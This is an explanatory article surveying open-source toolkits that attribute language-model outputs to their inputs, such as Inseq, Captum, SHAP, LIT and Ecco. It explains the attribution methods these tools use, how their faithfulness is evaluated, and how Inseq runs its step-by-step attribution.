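# Open-source toolkits for attributing the outputs of sequence generation models

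## What it means to attribute a generated text

An attribution toolkit for language models is a software library that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the text a model produced. The user supplies a model, an input and a choice of method, and the library returns a table of scores, which it can draw as a heatmap. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives some typical uses. A developer wants to know whether an invented fact in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. A safety researcher looks for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer.

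*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source library of the same name for models that generate text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended Captum, Meta's general open-source explainability library, to these models. Both libraries took most of their methods from research on classifiers, which sort an input into one of a set of categories. The methods fit text generators imperfectly because a generator makes a long series of predictions instead of one, and each prediction becomes part of the input for the next.

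### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a tokenizer may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. A decoding rule then picks a token, perhaps the most probable one, perhaps a random draw. The token joins the text and the model runs again. The probability of a whole output y given a prompt x is therefore a product:

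p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main designs for sequence generation models. An encoder-decoder model, such as T5 or BART, has one network that processes the source text and another that generates the output. The second network attends to its own earlier tokens through causal self-attention, in which no position can attend to later ones, and to the source through a separate mechanism, cross-attention. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, has a single network that processes the prompt and answer as one continuous text. This difference matters for attribution because an encoder-decoder model separates the input from the output so far, whereas in a decoder-only model the boundary is just a position in the text that the library has to track.

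### From a list of scores to a matrix

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution of a prediction as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of input feature i. One such vector is enough for a classifier. If a program labels a ten-word review "positive", the vector's ten numbers measure how much each word contributed to the label.

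Attributing a generated text requires a vector of importance scores for each generated token. Sarti and colleagues arrange these vectors as the columns of a matrix, where Aᵢⱼ is the importance of input i for output j. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each generation step is a classification over the vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can fill in one column. The columns get longer as the text does, because each generated token becomes an input for later ones. With five prompt tokens, the first generated token has five possible causes and the second has six.

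Sarti and colleagues print a small matrix of this kind for the translation model M2M-100, which translated "The teacher loses her job" as "De leraar verliest zijn baan". These are its columns for the last three Dutch words.

| | verliest | zijn | baan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| teacher | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| loses | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| her | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| job | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
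| De (generated) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| leraar (generated) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| verliest (generated) | | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| zijn (generated) | | | 0.26 |

The upper block shows source-side attribution and looks much like a word alignment, with the largest source score for "verliest" on "loses" and for "baan" on "job". The lower block shows target-side attribution. It has a stepped edge because a word cannot depend on itself or on later words. Its scores, which a table of source words alone would omit, are not small. In the column for "zijn" ("his"), which the model wrote where the source has "her", the generated words "leraar" (a male teacher) and "verliest" scored 0.13 and 0.18, compared with 0.21 for "her".

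The column includes scores for the generated words as well as the prompt, so the whole column doesn't measure the prompt's influence. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" helped the model predict "noir" because they make an adjective likely, but the prompt word that accounts for "noir" should be "black". To identify that word, the analyst holds the generated words fixed, so that they stay in the model's input at their actual values but cannot receive a score. Nguyen measured how much attribution generated tokens can take, using a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 120 factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's own generated tokens took 29% of the attribution and the question took 25%. Nguyen calls reading such a result as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered the self-attribution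 fallacy. A developer who makes this mistake while investigating an invented fact in a summary will adjust the decoding, when the trouble may lie in a sentence of the source document.

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) recomputed attributions token by token and found that early tokens depend mainly on the prompt, while later ones depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

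Walker and Ewetz argue that holding the generated words fixed can miss the prompt's indirect influence on an answer. Many methods explain a long answer by adding up the prompt scores of all its tokens and discarding the lower block, which holds the scores between generated tokens. Suppose the model first writes an intermediate result y₁, with scores of 0.9 for prompt token x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. It then writes the answer y₂, with scores of 0.8 for y₁ and 0.2 for x₂. The direct score of x₁ for the answer is zero. Following the path through y₁ gives x₁ a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and x₂ gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Walker and Ewetz do this for the whole matrix and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. For the multiplication to work, they have to set negative scores to zero and scale each column to add up to one, so the result only models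 how influence flows through the computation.

### What the score is a share of

Before running an attribution method, someone has to choose the number it explains, called the attributed function. The obvious candidates are the logit, probability and log probability of the generated token, which can produce different attributions for the same token. A token's probability depends on all the logits, so it can rise because the logits of other tokens fell. For the same reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw class score instead of the probability when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, since optimisation could increase the probability by lowering the scores of other classes.

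For a longer stretch of output the usual choice is the log probability of the sequence, which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) writes as

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for methods that are linear in the attributed function, such as ablation or Integrated Gradients, the prompt's scores for a sentence are the prompt rows of the matrix summed across its columns. With forced decoding, the user supplies a text instead of using the model's own output, and the library computes the probability the model assigns to that text. A user can also explain the difference between two candidate tokens, which is called contrastive attribution.

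The other choice is the baseline. Measuring a word's contribution means comparing the output with what the model would produce if the word were absent, but there is no natural way to give a model an absent word. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which no real token has. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.) They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero stands for a word with no importance. Miglani and colleagues recommend a replacement that keeps the sentence natural. In a prompt about a man in Palm Coast, Florida, they swap in Seattle, Washington. If the library replaced only the token "Palm", the prompt would name a city that does not exist, and the change in the output might reveal little about the original sentence. But with the natural replacement, the score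 measures only the effect of naming Palm Coast instead of Seattle, and excludes the effect of anything the two cities have in common.

### The standard methods and what they cost

Let f(S) be the value of the attributed function when the features in S keep their real values and the others take their baseline values. Suppose a prompt has two features, A and B, and the probability of the next token is 0.1 with neither, 0.1 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both. The change to explain is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Gradient-based methods also need values between these points, so let a and b range from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real value) and let f = 0.1 + 0.1b + 0.6ab, which matches all four probabilities.

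| Method | Score of feature i, out of n | Cost for one generated token | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | f(all) − f(all except i) | n + 1 calls | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Shapley values | mean of f(S with i) − f(S) over all orders of adding features | 2ⁿ calls; about n per order when sampling | 0.3, 0.4 |
| LIME | weight wᵢ in a linear model of f near the input | N calls, one per sample | 0.3 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.7 |
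| Saliency | size of ∂f/∂xᵢ | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Input times gradient | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · mean of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from baseline b to input x | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Attention weights | softmax of the match between two positions | no extra call | none |

Feature ablation removes one feature at a time. Without A the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so A scores 0.6. Without B it falls to 0.1, so B scores 0.7. The scores add up to 1.3, almost twice the total change to be explained, because A and B produce 0.6 only in combination. Removing either one eliminates that 0.6, so ablation counts it in both scores. Ablation scores redundant features too low. If A or B alone had been enough to reach 0.8, removing one would change nothing and both would score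 zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that results depend strongly on how many features one removes together.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Start from the baseline and add the features one by one. If A comes first it adds nothing and B then adds 0.7. If B comes first it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.6. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, which add up to 0.7. In general, with s for the number of features in S, the formula is

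φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing them exactly takes a model call for every subset of features, and a prompt of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 subsets. Libraries therefore estimate the scores by averaging each token's contribution over randomly drawn token orders.

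LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many damaged copies of the input, each with some words missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model g that minimises

Σ over samples z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

plus a penalty for using too many words. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original text grows. In one of their examples N is 5,000. In the two-feature case, a fit that weights all four combinations equally gives A and B 0.3 and 0.4, the Shapley values, though it predicts 0.65 for the full input where the model says 0.8. Palikhe and colleagues list that failure to match the output among LIME's weaknesses. As the weighting concentrates on copies close to the original, the scores drift towards ablation's 0.6 and 0.7. So the width σ, which the user may never look at, decides which of two quite different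 explanations comes out. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that always recover Shapley values, and the resulting method is Kernel SHAP.

Gradient-based methods avoid the repeated deletions. Saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for images, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input and uses its magnitude as the score. One backward pass scores every feature. Because tokens are discrete, the derivative for text is with respect to each token's embedding, and the library has to aggregate hundreds of values into one score per token. Summing the values keeps the sign, which is lost if the library takes the vector's length instead.

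Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which is not the same as how much each input contributes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivative is larger for the second investment, at 10 against 1.05. But with 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, input times gradient gives 1,050 and 100, which is how much each contributes to the total. Both methods use only the gradient at the current input, which can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x a score of zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

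Integrated Gradients is their remedy. It averages the gradient over small steps from the baseline to the input, so it captures increases in the output that happened earlier along the path. The scores should add up to f(input) − f(baseline), a property called completeness, and if the sum is off, more steps are needed. Between 20 and 300 are usually enough, but a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The method agrees with Shapley values on A and B, but the two can differ. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

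Completeness can fail in newer models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Nguyen found that the choice of sub-networks can jump along the path from the baseline, which leaves a large gap in the sum. Holding the choice fixed shrinks the gap substantially. Pramanik and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue more broadly that most existing methods rest on linear approximations that miss how decoder-only models generate text. Their argument promotes their own method, which adds second derivatives, but it does apply to the 0.6 that A and B share, which a single slope cannot divide.

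Attention weights require the least extra computation of any score, because the model computes them anyway. At each position a transformer, the type of network used by the models named here, mixes in information from other positions, and the weight αᵢⱼ is the share of position j in the mix at position i. Every attention head in every layer has its own set of weights, so the user must average them or choose among them. A large weight also does not guarantee a large contribution. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), using a formula from earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues, defines the contribution as αᵢⱼ · v(xⱼ), where v(xⱼ) is the vector that token j passes on. If that vector is tiny, the weight hardly matters. The table has no entry for A and B because attention weights have no attributed function. At a given step they are the same whichever candidate token one wants to explain.

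All these counts are for one generated token. For an answer of 50 tokens to a prompt of 100, ablating the prompt separately at every step takes 50 × 101 = 5,050 calls. A model generates text one token at a time, but as *TPA* (2025) notes, it can score a finished text in a single parallel pass, so 101 calls cover the prompt rows of the whole matrix. Gradient methods gain less from this because each generated token still needs its own backward pass. Inseq works through the output token by token.

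### Faithful or merely convincing

The methods give two different answers for A and B, and neither answer comes from an arithmetic mistake. Choosing between them requires a standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that two standards should be kept separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people.

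An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every heatmap would be unfaithful. Their more worrying case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. For the same reason, they reject human annotation as a test of faithfulness. People mark the words that ought to matter, and a model that got the answer wrong may well have used others. The same problem applies to the Dutch matrix. Readers would find the match between "job" and "baan" reassuring whatever the model had done, so their reaction is not evidence that the matrix is faithful.

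The explanation still has to be tested against the model, for instance by erasing the words with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass every such test, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

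## Tools before 2023, built mostly for classifiers

Before 2023 there were few ready-made tools for attributing generated text, and researchers mostly wrote their own code for each study. Most of those studies dealt with machine translation. The first example Sarti and colleagues give is Bahdanau and colleagues (2015), whose translation model computed attention weights over the source words at each output step. People could read patterns in these weights as a word alignment. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) instead used perturbation, changing the source sentence and observing the effect on the translation, to find biases in translation systems. Later groups, including Ding and colleagues (2019), He and colleagues (2019) and Voita and colleagues (2021), used gradient-based methods to study word alignment, coreference (working out which noun a pronoun refers to) and changes in a model during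 training.

Alignment was convenient to study because people can judge it at a glance. But matching a human alignment only makes a table plausible, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A harder test is whether the scores can detect hallucinations, which are parts of a translation that the source doesn't support. Sarti and colleagues cite several studies from 2022 and 2023 that used attribution scores this way.

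None of this produced a shared library. The libraries that did appear came mostly out of work on classifiers.

### Captum and SHAP

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's library for models written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. The library offers gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients and perturbation-based ones such as feature ablation. All are called the same way, so comparing two methods takes little extra code. Captum can also score the units of a hidden layer instead of the input. Much of the engineering went into speed. Feature ablation on a single image took 140 seconds on one graphics processor and 22 seconds on eight.

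Captum also came with two ways to check an explanation against the model. The first, infidelity, shifts the input by a small random amount I, uses the scores to predict how much the output should change, and compares that with the real change:

infidelity = average of (I · Φ(x) − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

Here F is the model and Φ(x) is the list of scores. The second metric, maximum sensitivity, is the largest relative change in the scores when the input shifts slightly. On six short film reviews, Integrated Gradients had an infidelity of 0.00 and a maximum sensitivity between 0.02 and 0.05. These are good results, but the input shifts were tiny (around 0.03), so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a whole word is removed.

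Kokhlikyan and colleagues demonstrated Captum on a review classifier, a house-price model and a model that answers questions about pictures. Users could also try it on a text generator, since that is a PyTorch model too. In *Integrated Gradients and Text Generation*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, one user tried this with GPT-2, treating each generated token as the class to explain, but every score was zero. The user had found no guidance and asked whether explaining generated text was possible at all. Another user replied with much the same problem. In late 2023, Miglani and colleagues added to Captum an interface for language models that perturbs features the user defines.

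The SHAP library implements Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value method. In its usual text example, the user supplies a sentiment classifier and a masker, which hides tokens, and the library estimates Shapley values from the classifier's outputs on masked copies of a review. The documentation now also covers generators. One example, *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, treats predicting the next word as a classification problem. A wrapper keeps GPT-2's 100 most likely next words for a prompt ending "a herd of unicorns living in a", and the user can see which words of the prompt favoured "cave" and which favoured "forest".

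The other way is forced decoding. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* pairs the prompt "I know many people who are Russian." with the fixed continuation "They love their vodka!" and repeats this for other nationalities. With "Russian" in the prompt, the score for "vodka" was −6.92, against a baseline of −9.30 (a higher score means the word is more likely). The word "Russian" contributed +2.65, and the other words together lowered the score slightly. In the other prompts, "Italian" contributed +0.78 and "American" −0.52. Developers checking for bias can use these numbers to measure a stereotype in the model.

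SHAP scores only the prompt here, not "They love their", so it produces only the upper block of the attribution matrix. Other researchers have adapted SHAP to particular model types. Palikhe and colleagues list TransSHAP for BERT, which reads text but doesn't generate it, and TextGenSHAP for the encoder-decoder model T5.

### LIT, then and now

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser application built at Google to let users look at a dataset, see a model's predictions, ask for explanations and immediately test a changed input, all in one place. For attribution, LIT drew heatmaps from gradients or LIME, and it displayed the attention weights of each layer and head. In one example, the heatmap marked "not" and "ultimate" as important to a BERT classifier's prediction for the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster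 movie." Deleting "not" turned the prediction strongly positive, which supports the heatmap's result for that word.

Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2020) lists sequence generation among the tasks the tool covers. In one example from the paper, a T5 model summarising news wrote that a cricketer "was replaces as captain by former captain", and LIT showed that the model had given "by" a probability of 28.7%. To explain the error, Tenney and colleagues searched the training data for the 25 examples closest to the model's internal state and found "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. This explanation did not score any part of the input article.

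Sarti and colleagues objected that LIT needed a custom wrapper to work with models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard source of open language models. They also found its advanced interface hard to learn, which was inconvenient for someone with only a few examples to study, and thought it a poor fit for researchers who need the scores themselves. Tenney and colleagues had listed "Easy to use" among their design principles, with "only a small amount of code needed" to add a model.

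The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the small amount of code is the wrapper. The wrapper contains a prediction function and descriptions of the model's inputs and outputs, which LIT uses to decide which panels to display. This design also lets LIT work with any framework that Python can run. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, methods that need access to the model's internals, such as Integrated Gradients, require more code in LIT than in Captum. The complaint about access to scores is weaker, since a user could run LIT's LIME component from an ordinary script and get a list of tokens with their importance. Sarti and colleagues were probably right about the setup for someone with one Hugging Face model and ten sentences, but a team comparing two models over thousands of examples might well have accepted it.

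LIT has since gained proper attribution for generated text. Version 1.1 added a module called Sequence Salience, according to *Releases* by PAIR, the Google group that maintains LIT. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes how the user selects part of the output, or supplies a different text for forced decoding, and the module colours all the text before the selection by its score. The module offers saliency (scored by the length of the gradient vector) and input times gradient, which its makers chose because they take little compute. It supports GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral out of the box, and can use Inseq or Captum to compute the scores.

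Because a prompt may run to thousands of tokens, Sequence Salience can sum the scores over each word, sentence or paragraph. A long sentence can then look important just because it is long. Tenney and colleagues judged this a minor problem after looking at a few cases.

Their main example is a prompt for recommending dishes. A diner likes cheese and can't eat eggs, but the model calls quiche lorraine "worth trying". The heatmap for that recommendation highlights a line in one of the prompt's worked examples, which notes that onion soup contains onions, an ingredient the example's customer dislikes. The developer then spots the mistake on the next line, where the example recommends the soup anyway.

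In a second example, on a school arithmetic problem, removing the calculation notes from the prompt concentrated the scores on the relevant numbers, but the model still got the answer wrong. Both are illustrations by the tool's makers, who acknowledge that most methods of this kind do not causally predict what a model will do.

LIT is still available and in use, but new releases have stopped. Version 1.3, which made the tool easier to run on Google Cloud, came out in October 2024 (SourceForge, 2024). The latest release, 1.3.1, is almost two years old, and the package had 6,641 downloads in a month (Ecosyste.ms, *lit-nlp*). The "L" now stands for "Learning" because the tool is no longer limited to text. According to the project's front page (PAIR, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*), a small team is still actively developing LIT, and people who want to use it with their own models still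 need to write a wrapper.

### Ecco and the look inside GPT-2

*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) was closer to what a researcher of text generation needed. Alammar noted that most work on attribution scores concerned classification, and built a Python library that lets a user generate text and inspect it token by token. The library runs in Jupyter notebooks and loads models directly from Hugging Face. In one example, GPT2-XL correctly gives the year of Shakespeare's birth as two tokens, "15" and "64". When the user hovers over "64", the earlier tokens darken according to their scores, and a second view shows the scores as percentages.

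The method, input times gradient, scores each word by the length of the resulting vector, so the heatmap doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the chance of "64". In 2021 the feature worked only for GPT-2 models.

Ecco offers attribution alongside other ways to inspect a model's internals. It can show how the ranking of candidate words changes from layer to layer, which attribution scores for the finished output would not reveal. For "The keys to the cabinet", a small version of GPT-2 ranked "is" above "are" in five layers, and only the last layer put the correct verb first.

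Sarti and colleagues, who developed Inseq, wrote that Ecco excels at qualitative work on model internals, while Inseq suits repeated quantitative measurement. Ecco's documentation similarly describes a library of interactive visualisations, partly for a general audience, and Alammar, who developed Ecco, advised researchers to use visualisations as a starting point for testable hypotheses. Ecco later supported models other than GPT-2, including the encoder-decoder models T5 and T0, according to Ecosyste.ms. SourcePulse's *ecco by jalammar* lists several attribution methods taken from Captum, but still describes the library as an alpha release.

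### Thermostat, transformers-interpret and ferret

Three smaller projects made classifier attribution faster, simpler or easier to check. *Thermostat* (Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021) saves users computing time by providing over 200,000 precomputed explanations, which took more than 10,000 hours of processor time to produce. They come from five Captum methods run on five types of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa. A user downloads a set with two lines of code, naming the dataset, model and method in a short label such as "imdb-bert-lig".

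Having so many explanations in one place makes it easy to see how little the methods agree. Feldhus and colleagues compared how LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same tokens, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.03 for a BERT model classifying film reviews and 0.10 for one judging whether one sentence follows from another. They covered only classification because interpreting models for other tasks, such as translation, was "still an open problem".

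Transformers-interpret (Pierse, 2021) applies Captum to Hugging Face models and visualizes the results. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) note that it supports only a limited number of methods. They built their own library, *ferret*, to determine which of several conflicting explanations to believe, a question raised by Thermostat's figures. Its Benchmark class takes a Hugging Face classifier and its tokenizer, runs gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, and evaluates the results on six measures. Three measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after deleting the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain. The library averages both over cuts from 10% to 100% of the tokens. The third compares the scores with the effect of deleting each token in turn. The other three measure plausibility by how much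 the explanation overlaps with words that human annotators marked.

One of their examples is the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment model rated 92% positive.

| Method | "Great" | "great" | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
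| LIME | −0.07 | −0.24 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

SHAP attributes the mistake to the two uses of "great", while LIME counts both words against a positive rating. A user with only the LIME heatmap would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this model. On ten examples of hate speech, SHAP again scored best on faithfulness, but plain gradients agreed most closely with the human annotators. One sentence and ten examples are too few to rank the methods in general.

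Attanasio and colleagues also compared ferret with other libraries. They said Captum had no evaluation functions, although it includes infidelity and maximum sensitivity. They also noted that Inseq has no built-in evaluation metrics, which is a more lasting gap. Ferret could evaluate explanations but, as Sarti and colleagues note, did not support sequence generation models, so anyone attributing generated text still had to write their own faithfulness tests.

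## Inseq in 2023: how it attributes a sequence step by step

Sarti and colleagues built Inseq so that researchers studying text generators would not have to write new attribution code each time. They described it as the first tool aimed explicitly at tasks such as machine translation, code writing and dialogue. Their 2023 paper covers version 0.4.0. According to Inseq's release notes, version 0.2.0 added scores for generated words, 0.3.0 added decoder-only models such as GPT-2, 0.3.3 added attention weights, and 0.4.0 added the first perturbation-based methods. So Inseq began as a tool for encoder-decoder models, and some of its options only make sense for them.

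Sarti and colleagues set out four design principles for Inseq. The library should be research- and generation-oriented, meaning that it should cover many kinds of sequence generation models and prioritize new methods, so that researchers can compare these fairly with established ones. Inseq therefore takes its models from Hugging Face's Transformers library and most of its methods from Captum, then adds newer methods such as Discretized Integrated Gradients. It should also be scalable, from analyzing one sentence on a toy model to computing statistics on a large model's predictions across a dataset. For this, it provides batching, a command-line tool and support for compressed models.

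The third principle is that Inseq should be beginner-friendly. A non-expert can produce a heatmap with three lines of code because the library has default settings for everything else. The last principle is that it should be extensible, so experienced users can replace the defaults, including the attributed function, with their own functions.

### One call from start to finish

Inseq's introductory guide uses a small model that translates English into French. After importing the library, the user writes:

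```
model = inseq.load_model("Helsinki-NLP/opus-mt-en-fr", "saliency")
out = model.attribute("Hello world, here's the Inseq library!")
out.show()
```

The first line downloads the model from Hugging Face and attaches an attribution method to it. Inseq wraps the model in a class with two parts. One handles the architecture, arranging inputs differently for encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and the other handles the software framework, including the tokenizer. Sarti and colleagues separated them so that developers could later add other frameworks, or speech models, without redesigning the library. Version 0.4.0 handled only text, and the later documentation page *Main Functions* still lists Transformers as the only supported framework.

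Attaching a gradient-based method also changes the model slightly. According to Inseq's *Attribution Methods*, the library replaces the token embedding layer with a Captum version. This lets the method feed in embeddings that don't correspond to any real token, as Integrated Gradients must do between the baseline and the input. Inseq restores the original layer when the user detaches the method.

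The second line does most of the work. Inseq first lets the model write the whole translation, "Bonjour le monde, voici la bibliothèque Inseq!", which takes 12 tokens including the marker that ends the text. Only then does it begin the attribution. Inseq's source code, in a version later than 0.4.0, shows a loop that does the following for each token of the translation:

1. It gives the model the English sentence and all the French tokens before the current one.
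2. It computes the attributed function for the current token. The default is the token's probability.
3. It runs the attribution method, which returns scores for the inputs.
4. It stores these scores as one column of the attribution matrix, adds the current token to the input and moves on.

For "monde", the third token, the model therefore receives the English sentence and "Bonjour le". The saliency method then takes the derivative of the probability of "monde", given that text, with respect to the input embeddings. Because the output is already complete, the scores are the same whether the decoding rule picked "monde" as the most probable token or drew it at random.

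Saliency needs 12 backward passes for this sentence, one per token. Integrated Gradients needs many more. In one of their translation examples, Sarti and colleagues use 300 points between the baseline and the input, processing them 100 at a time to limit memory use. With 300 points per token, the 12 French tokens would take 3,600 gradient computations.

The model represents each token by 512 numbers, and saliency scores each one. For 13 English tokens and 12 French ones, this gives a 13 × 12 × 512 array of 79,872 scores. The third line, `out.show()`, reduces these to 156 scores in a 13 × 12 heatmap. By default, Inseq takes the Euclidean length of each vector of 512 scores, then scales each column to add up to one. Users can still access the full array to merge the scores differently.

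The user can view the heatmap in a notebook or on the command line, export it as a web page, or save the scores as a JSON file. The file also records the model, the method, the settings and the running time, so another researcher can tell how the scores were computed. Since version 0.3.3, Inseq can export the scores in a format readable by pandas, the standard Python library for data tables.

For forced decoding, Inseq skips generation and attributes the supplied text in the same loop. Users can therefore check which parts of the input would support a desired answer, or compare two translations that differ in one word. Sarti and colleagues caution that forced decoding has limits when the supplied text is very different from what the model would generate on its own, and cite work by Vamvas and Sennrich on this problem.

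### Source words only, or generated words too

With an encoder-decoder model, Inseq scores only the source text by default, leaving the lower block of the matrix empty. The user can fill in that block by setting `attribute_target`, which also scores the generated words.

Sarti and colleagues recommend including the generated words in most cases. They gave Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, the prompt "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", and it generated "yes" followed by an end marker. The matrix showed that the model relied on the "yes" to predict the end marker, which a table of source scores would not have shown. Source scores alone are more useful for word alignment.

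If the generated words are left out, the default scaling makes the source scores in each column add up to one, even for a token that depended mostly on earlier output. A source-only heatmap therefore shows how much each source word mattered relative to the others, but not how much the source mattered overall.

Decoder-only models have no separate source, so the option does not apply to them. Inseq finds where the prompt ends and makes columns only for the tokens after it. Each column contains scores for all earlier tokens, whether they came from the user or the model, so a user who wants only the prompt's scores has to select those rows afterwards.

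### The nine methods of version 0.4.0

| Family | Method | How it scores a token | Can score an intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Saliency | Derivative of the attributed function | Yes |
| Gradient-based | Input times gradient | The derivative multiplied by the input | Yes |
| Gradient-based | DeepLIFT | Traces differences in the model's activations between the input and a baseline back to each token | Yes |
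| Gradient-based | GradientSHAP | Averages gradients at random points between baseline and input | No |
| Gradient-based | Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients along a straight line from baseline to input | Yes |
| Gradient-based | Discretized Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients along a path that passes near real words | No |
| Internals-based | Attention weights | Reads the weights from the model | Yes |
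| Perturbation-based | Occlusion | Replaces one token at a time and measures the change | No |
| Perturbation-based | LIME | Fits a simple model to the results of many altered inputs | No |

The last column follows Sarti and colleagues' own table. A layer method traces the output back to the activations of a chosen layer, rather than to the word embeddings, and scores how much the model's state at each position in that layer mattered. Sarti and colleagues used this to look for the layers in which GPT-2 recalls facts. They list saliency and input times gradient together as supporting layers, but *Attribution Methods* has gradient-based layer classes only for input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. In the later source code, these layer methods also do not support scoring the generated words of an encoder-decoder model.

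Occlusion is feature ablation applied to single tokens. By default, Inseq replaces a token's embedding with that of the "unknown" token, the placeholder some tokenizers use for text they can't represent. Inseq's developers adapted its LIME implementation from one that Atanasova and colleagues wrote for classifiers.

Inseq introduced attention weights as an attribution method in version 0.3.3, averaging the heads of the final layer by default. Users could instead choose, for example, to average the first five layers and then take the maximum over heads 0, 2, 5 and 7. In later code, setting an attributed function for this method triggers a warning that the function will have no effect.

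### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, identify a weakness of Integrated Gradients on text. The method follows a straight line from a baseline embedding to the embedding of the real word. While the points between a black image and a photograph are darker versions of that photograph, a point between two embeddings may be far from every word in the vocabulary. The model never learned to process such points, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles language.

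Their method bends the path so that it passes close to real words. It then adds up the gradient at each point on the path, multiplied by the size of the step to the next one:

score of dimension i = Σ over points k of ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ · (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

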